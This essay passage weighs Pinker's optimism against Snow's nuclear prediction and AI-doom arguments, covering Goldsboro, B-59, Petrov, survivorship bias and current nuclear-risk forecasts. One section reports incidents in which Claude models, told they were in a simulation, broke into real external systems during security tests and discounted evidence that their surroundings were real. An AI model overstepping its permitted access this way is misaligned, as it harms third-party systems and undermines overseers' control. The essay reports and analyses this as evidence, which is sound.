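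Whether AI is a distraction depends on how dangerous it is, so our limited capacity for worry doesn't show that the danger is small. The survey is better evidence, but it doesn't show that gloom caused the selfishness. Snow, Yudkowsky and Soares all tell readers that disaster is avoidable and name the agreement that would avoid it. But Pinker has a point about tone. He thinks people are more likely to face a problem when they believe they can solve it (p. 311), and a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may put off some of the people the book is meant to persuade.

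### The claims about AI after eight years

Some of Pinker's own predictions have aged badly. He wrote in 2018 that as far as he knew there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence, because the idea was commercially dubious and barely coherent (p. 298). This was wrong at the time. DeepMind had been pursuing general AI since 2010, and OpenAI published a charter devoted to it two months after the book appeared. He also described the systems of the day as idiot savants that could hardly handle problems they had not been set up to solve. That was fair then, but a single model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss the law. By the standard he applies to Snow, this record should lower our confidence in his judgement of AI, though it doesn't refute his arguments about motives and testing.

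He also expected developers to test AI systems before using them and to adjust them for safety along the way, as engineers do with other technologies (p. 300). Developers do test them, but the tests have gone wrong. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

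The incidents count against the idea that a system clever enough to do serious harm must also be sensible enough to avoid it. The models were skilled enough to break into companies' computers but still misjudged where they were. However, they were carrying out hacking tasks people had assigned, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they were trying to gain power, so Pinker could fairly say that this looks more like an industrial accident than a revolt.

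In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Its best guess was that the claim was right, which fits Pinker's view that nobody needs to panic. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or to training that had given them good aims. If that is correct, the risk will stay low as the models improve only if the safeguards and training improve too.

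## Do near misses and survivorship weaken the case against Snow?

Near misses and survivorship support the claim that the danger was serious more than the claim that a detonation was certain. A defender of Snow can argue that bombs nearly went off several times, in the 1960s and afterwards, so luck had a good deal to do with why none did. The defender can also argue that survivors tend to underrate what spared them.

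### What the quiet years show

If "certainty" means a 99% chance within ten years, Snow's forecast implies an annual probability of about 37%. The ten years passed without the explosion he predicted, an outcome about 90 times as likely if the annual probability was 1% as if it was 37%.

| Annual probability of a detonation | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 66 quiet years (to December 2026) |
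|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

The record is much less useful for choosing between the two lower rows. Ten quiet years barely separate them, and even 66 such years favour 0.1% over 1% by less than two to one. The difference matters, because a detonation within a century is more likely than not at the 1% a year that Pinker called unacceptable, but only about 10% likely at 0.1%. To say anything about risks this small, one has to look at what happened in the years when no bomb went off.

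### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961, three days before *Science* printed Snow's address, a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton hydrogen bombs. The break-up started the same arming sequence as a deliberate drop, whereas at Palomares and Thule the danger came from conventional explosives going off in a crash.

According to reports by the Sandia weapons laboratory, published by the National Security Archive (2022), the aircraft pulled lanyards as it broke apart, which removed the safety pins from the first bomb. The bomb's parachute opened and its thermal battery came on. It went through the rest of its normal arming sequence and landed almost intact, but it did not explode, because the switch that a crew uses to arm it was still set to "safe".

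The second bomb's parachute failed, so its arming sequence stopped earlier. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the impact then turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts the bomb needed to detonate.

Parker Jones, a Sandia scientist who reviewed the accident eight years later, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe, as The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports. He found that three of the four safety devices had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). American officials long maintained there had been little or no danger, and the switch did work as its designers intended.

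Only one switch prevented an explosion, but the danger depended on how likely that switch was to fail. If it would have failed in one such crash in a thousand, the people of North Carolina were fairly safe; if one in five, they were lucky. The same type of switch did fail in other incidents. The usual reason for fitting four safety devices is that they are unlikely to fail together, but in this crash a single cause defeated three of them at once.

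Sandia's engineers never found a firm figure for the risk either. After the accidents of the 1960s, officials adopted a standard that capped the annual risk of a detonation at one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. But in the mid-1970s Sandia concluded that it could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some kinds of accident. William Stevens, who had worked on weapon safety there for about thirty years, wrote in 2001 that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

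### The submarine B-59, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet navy sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October 1962 American ships were hunting one of them, B-59, and dropping practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Its batteries were exhausted, and that night it came up among American destroyers and aircraft. Accounts of what its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did next come from memories that don't quite agree.

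Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. In his only known public account, a 1997 talk translated by the National Security Archive (2022), he described planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, powerful searchlights, and more than 300 shells from automatic cannons. He said the lights blinded Savitsky, who could not understand what was happening. According to Arkhipov, the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and nobody would then have stopped to ask whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or past it. He did not say that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo, and he left out his own part.

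Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, went further in a 2012 interview. He said that Savitsky believed war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. By his account, a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, and Arkhipov, who had seen that the Americans were only signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order for the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

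Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio-intercept team on B-59, said the outburst came before the submarine surfaced. In his account, printed in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), Savitsky shouted "We're going to blast them now!" but then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. Neither Ketov nor Orlov witnessed the exchange on the conning tower.

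Popular retellings add something like a vote. In The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), the captain and the political officer had both agreed to fire, and Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be on that submarine. Ketov described a colleague persuading a frightened man to change his mind, and mentioned no vote.

Even on Ketov's account, several steps remained before anyone could have fired. But this incident is still the strongest evidence that luck mattered, because much depended on a blocked stairway and on which officer was standing beside the captain. One nuclear torpedo would have fulfilled Snow's prediction. President Kennedy thought the chance of war with the Soviet Union during the crisis was "between one in three and even" (Stigler 2016, *The Danger of False Peril*). His estimate may have been too high, but he made it without knowing about B-59.

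### Petrov's false alarm, September 1983

The best-known near miss came long after Snow's ten years, so it is evidence about how dangerous the nuclear age has been, but not about his deadline. On the night of 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet command centre reported that a satellite had detected a missile launched from the United States, and then several more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, checked the satellite's pictures, found nothing to confirm the launches, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a surprise American attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new warning system was not yet reliable. An investigation later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

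Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the usual story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, as earlier alarms had, and there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat it as real. If they had treated it as real, the most they could have done at that point was join the political leaders in issuing a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. Under Soviet procedure, they would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to fire.

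Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button," though he also credited Petrov with courage. Petrov believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. Such a report would have given the generals worse information, but Podvig's account suggests that they would still have waited.

Podvig acknowledges that his evidence has limits. There are almost no Soviet documents on such incidents, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Procedures also show only what leaders were supposed to do, and frightened leaders might have departed from them.

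### Luck or safeguards?

In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) counted at least 13 cases since 1962 in which somebody nearly used nuclear weapons. They concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had sometimes prevented disaster by breaking protocol. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist and co-author of the report, has argued that people who credit good control for every escape become overconfident about the next crisis.

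*"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Tertrais found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had almost always been careful and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear use. Pinker also holds that the safeguards worked and that lists of close calls inflate the danger (pp. 310–313).

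The false alarms mostly support Tertrais. In November 1979 the North American warning centre reported a Soviet attack, and President Carter's national security adviser was about to phone him when word came that it was a mistake, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. But in three of the four such incidents that PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* covers, officers dismissed the alarm because satellites showed no massive attack. Podvig describes a fault in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet command centres an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised the mistake. Safeguards that rely on a second source of information or a person's common sense seem to have worked well.

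Goldsboro and B-59 are harder to explain in this way. Luck and safeguards can both be part of the explanation there. A safeguard did stop the bomb at Goldsboro, but it was partly luck that the crash had not disabled that safeguard too.

A long list of near misses without a detonation is also evidence that most of them carried little risk. If each of Tertrais's 49 cases had carried a 10% chance of a detonation, the chance of no detonation in any of them would have been under 1%. At 1% each, it would have been about 61%. Unless the world has been extraordinarily lucky, the average case must have been fairly safe, though a few could have been very dangerous.

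Suppose that Goldsboro and B-59, two near misses in Snow's decade, each had a 5% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion. The figure is invented but doesn't seem absurd. Together they would have made a detonation about 10% likely over the decade, or roughly 1% a year. Near misses can therefore give a reason to prefer an estimate of 1% a year to one of 0.1%, which the years without a detonation cannot do alone. But they can't justify Snow's certainty. The two incidents would have made a detonation 99% likely only if each had a 90% chance of ending in one, and none of the accounts supports a chance anywhere near that high.

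### Survivorship and the anthropic shadow

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a danger only from cases that escaped it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns little about the diet, because he picked people who had already lived to 100.

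Survivorship bias hardly affects Snow's literal forecast. If a bomb had exploded on an airfield, billions of people would have survived to report it. The bias becomes serious only for disasters that leave few or no witnesses.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large it might be. They were mainly interested in asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions, but their formula applies to war as well. Let *P* be the chance of a war in some past period, and *Q* the chance that such a war leaves no observers. (They use *Q* for the chance of survival instead.) Observers exist afterwards unless there was a war and it killed everyone, so the chance that they exist is 1 − *PQ*. The chance that there was a war and it left observers is *P*(1 − *Q*). Survivors therefore find a war in their past with probability

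*P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*).

If the true chance of war is 50%, the results are as follows:

| Chance that a war leaves no observers (*Q*) | Chance that survivors find a war in their past |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

In the top row the bias is negligible. Nuclear war probably belongs near this row, since even a very large one would likely leave survivors. In the third row, which is the example Ćirković and his co-authors give, survivors who took their history at face value would seem to underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. In the bottom row, which covers human extinction, including by AI, the record is blank however high *P* is. For such events, they say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

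Thomas thinks this is a mistake, because survival is itself evidence that the risk was low. If a thousand planets each face a 50% risk of extinction per decade and another thousand face a 1% risk, about 31 of the dangerous planets and 951 of the safer ones will still have inhabitants after five decades. All the survivors have gone five decades without extinction, but 97% of them live on the safer planets, so they are right to find that record reassuring.

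He makes a similar point about the factor of 5.5. Survivors who were told that the true chance of a catastrophe was 50% per period should expect to find traces of one in only about one past period in eleven. But survivors don't know the true chance and have to estimate it from the traces. If they find traces in one period in eleven over a long history, their best estimate of the chance is about one in eleven. A world with a true chance of 50% would almost never have lasted long enough to produce that record.

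Someone could object that survivors can learn nothing from their survival, because they had to find themselves alive. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian could have found a dead planet, so she learns something about the risk by finding a living one. A person on Earth has the same information about the planet and should draw the same conclusion. The reply depends on how to assign probabilities when the number of observers is a matter of chance, and Thomas expects that part to be controversial. His view still seems better, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

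The dispute makes little practical difference for nuclear weapons, because smaller disasters leave plenty of witnesses. If accidents or reckless governments often set off bombs, there should be at least one ruined airfield or city since 1945. Even Thomas's argument gives only limited comfort about AI, because surviving a period is evidence only about the dangers present during it. If nobody has yet built a system capable of causing human extinction, the years so far are very weak evidence about what would happen once somebody did.

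### Present estimates of nuclear risk

The most systematic recent study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people. The specialists put the chance at 5% and the superforecasters at 1%, according to *Composite model* (2026), a blog analysis of the risk of great-power war. Spread evenly over the period, these come to about 1 in 400 and 1 in 2,000 a year.

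Other forecasts cover different events, so they are not directly comparable. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from the first year of the war in Ukraine, participants put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%, and thought the annual risk during the Cold War had been similar. They considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely route to escalation, which is close to what Snow feared. When *Composite model* collected its figures in June 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus was a 35% chance of a nuclear detonation by 2050, or about 1.8% a year.

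The decimal places in these estimates don't deserve much weight. In March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. According to figures reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the highest estimate was four million times the lowest. The historical record can't settle such disagreements, since 66 years without a catastrophe would be 85% likely at the specialists' rate and 97% likely at the superforecasters'.

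All these estimates are far below the 37% a year that Snow's certainty required. The Metaculus question is the closest to Snow's prediction. If its rate held steady, the chance of a detonation would reach 99% only after about 250 years.
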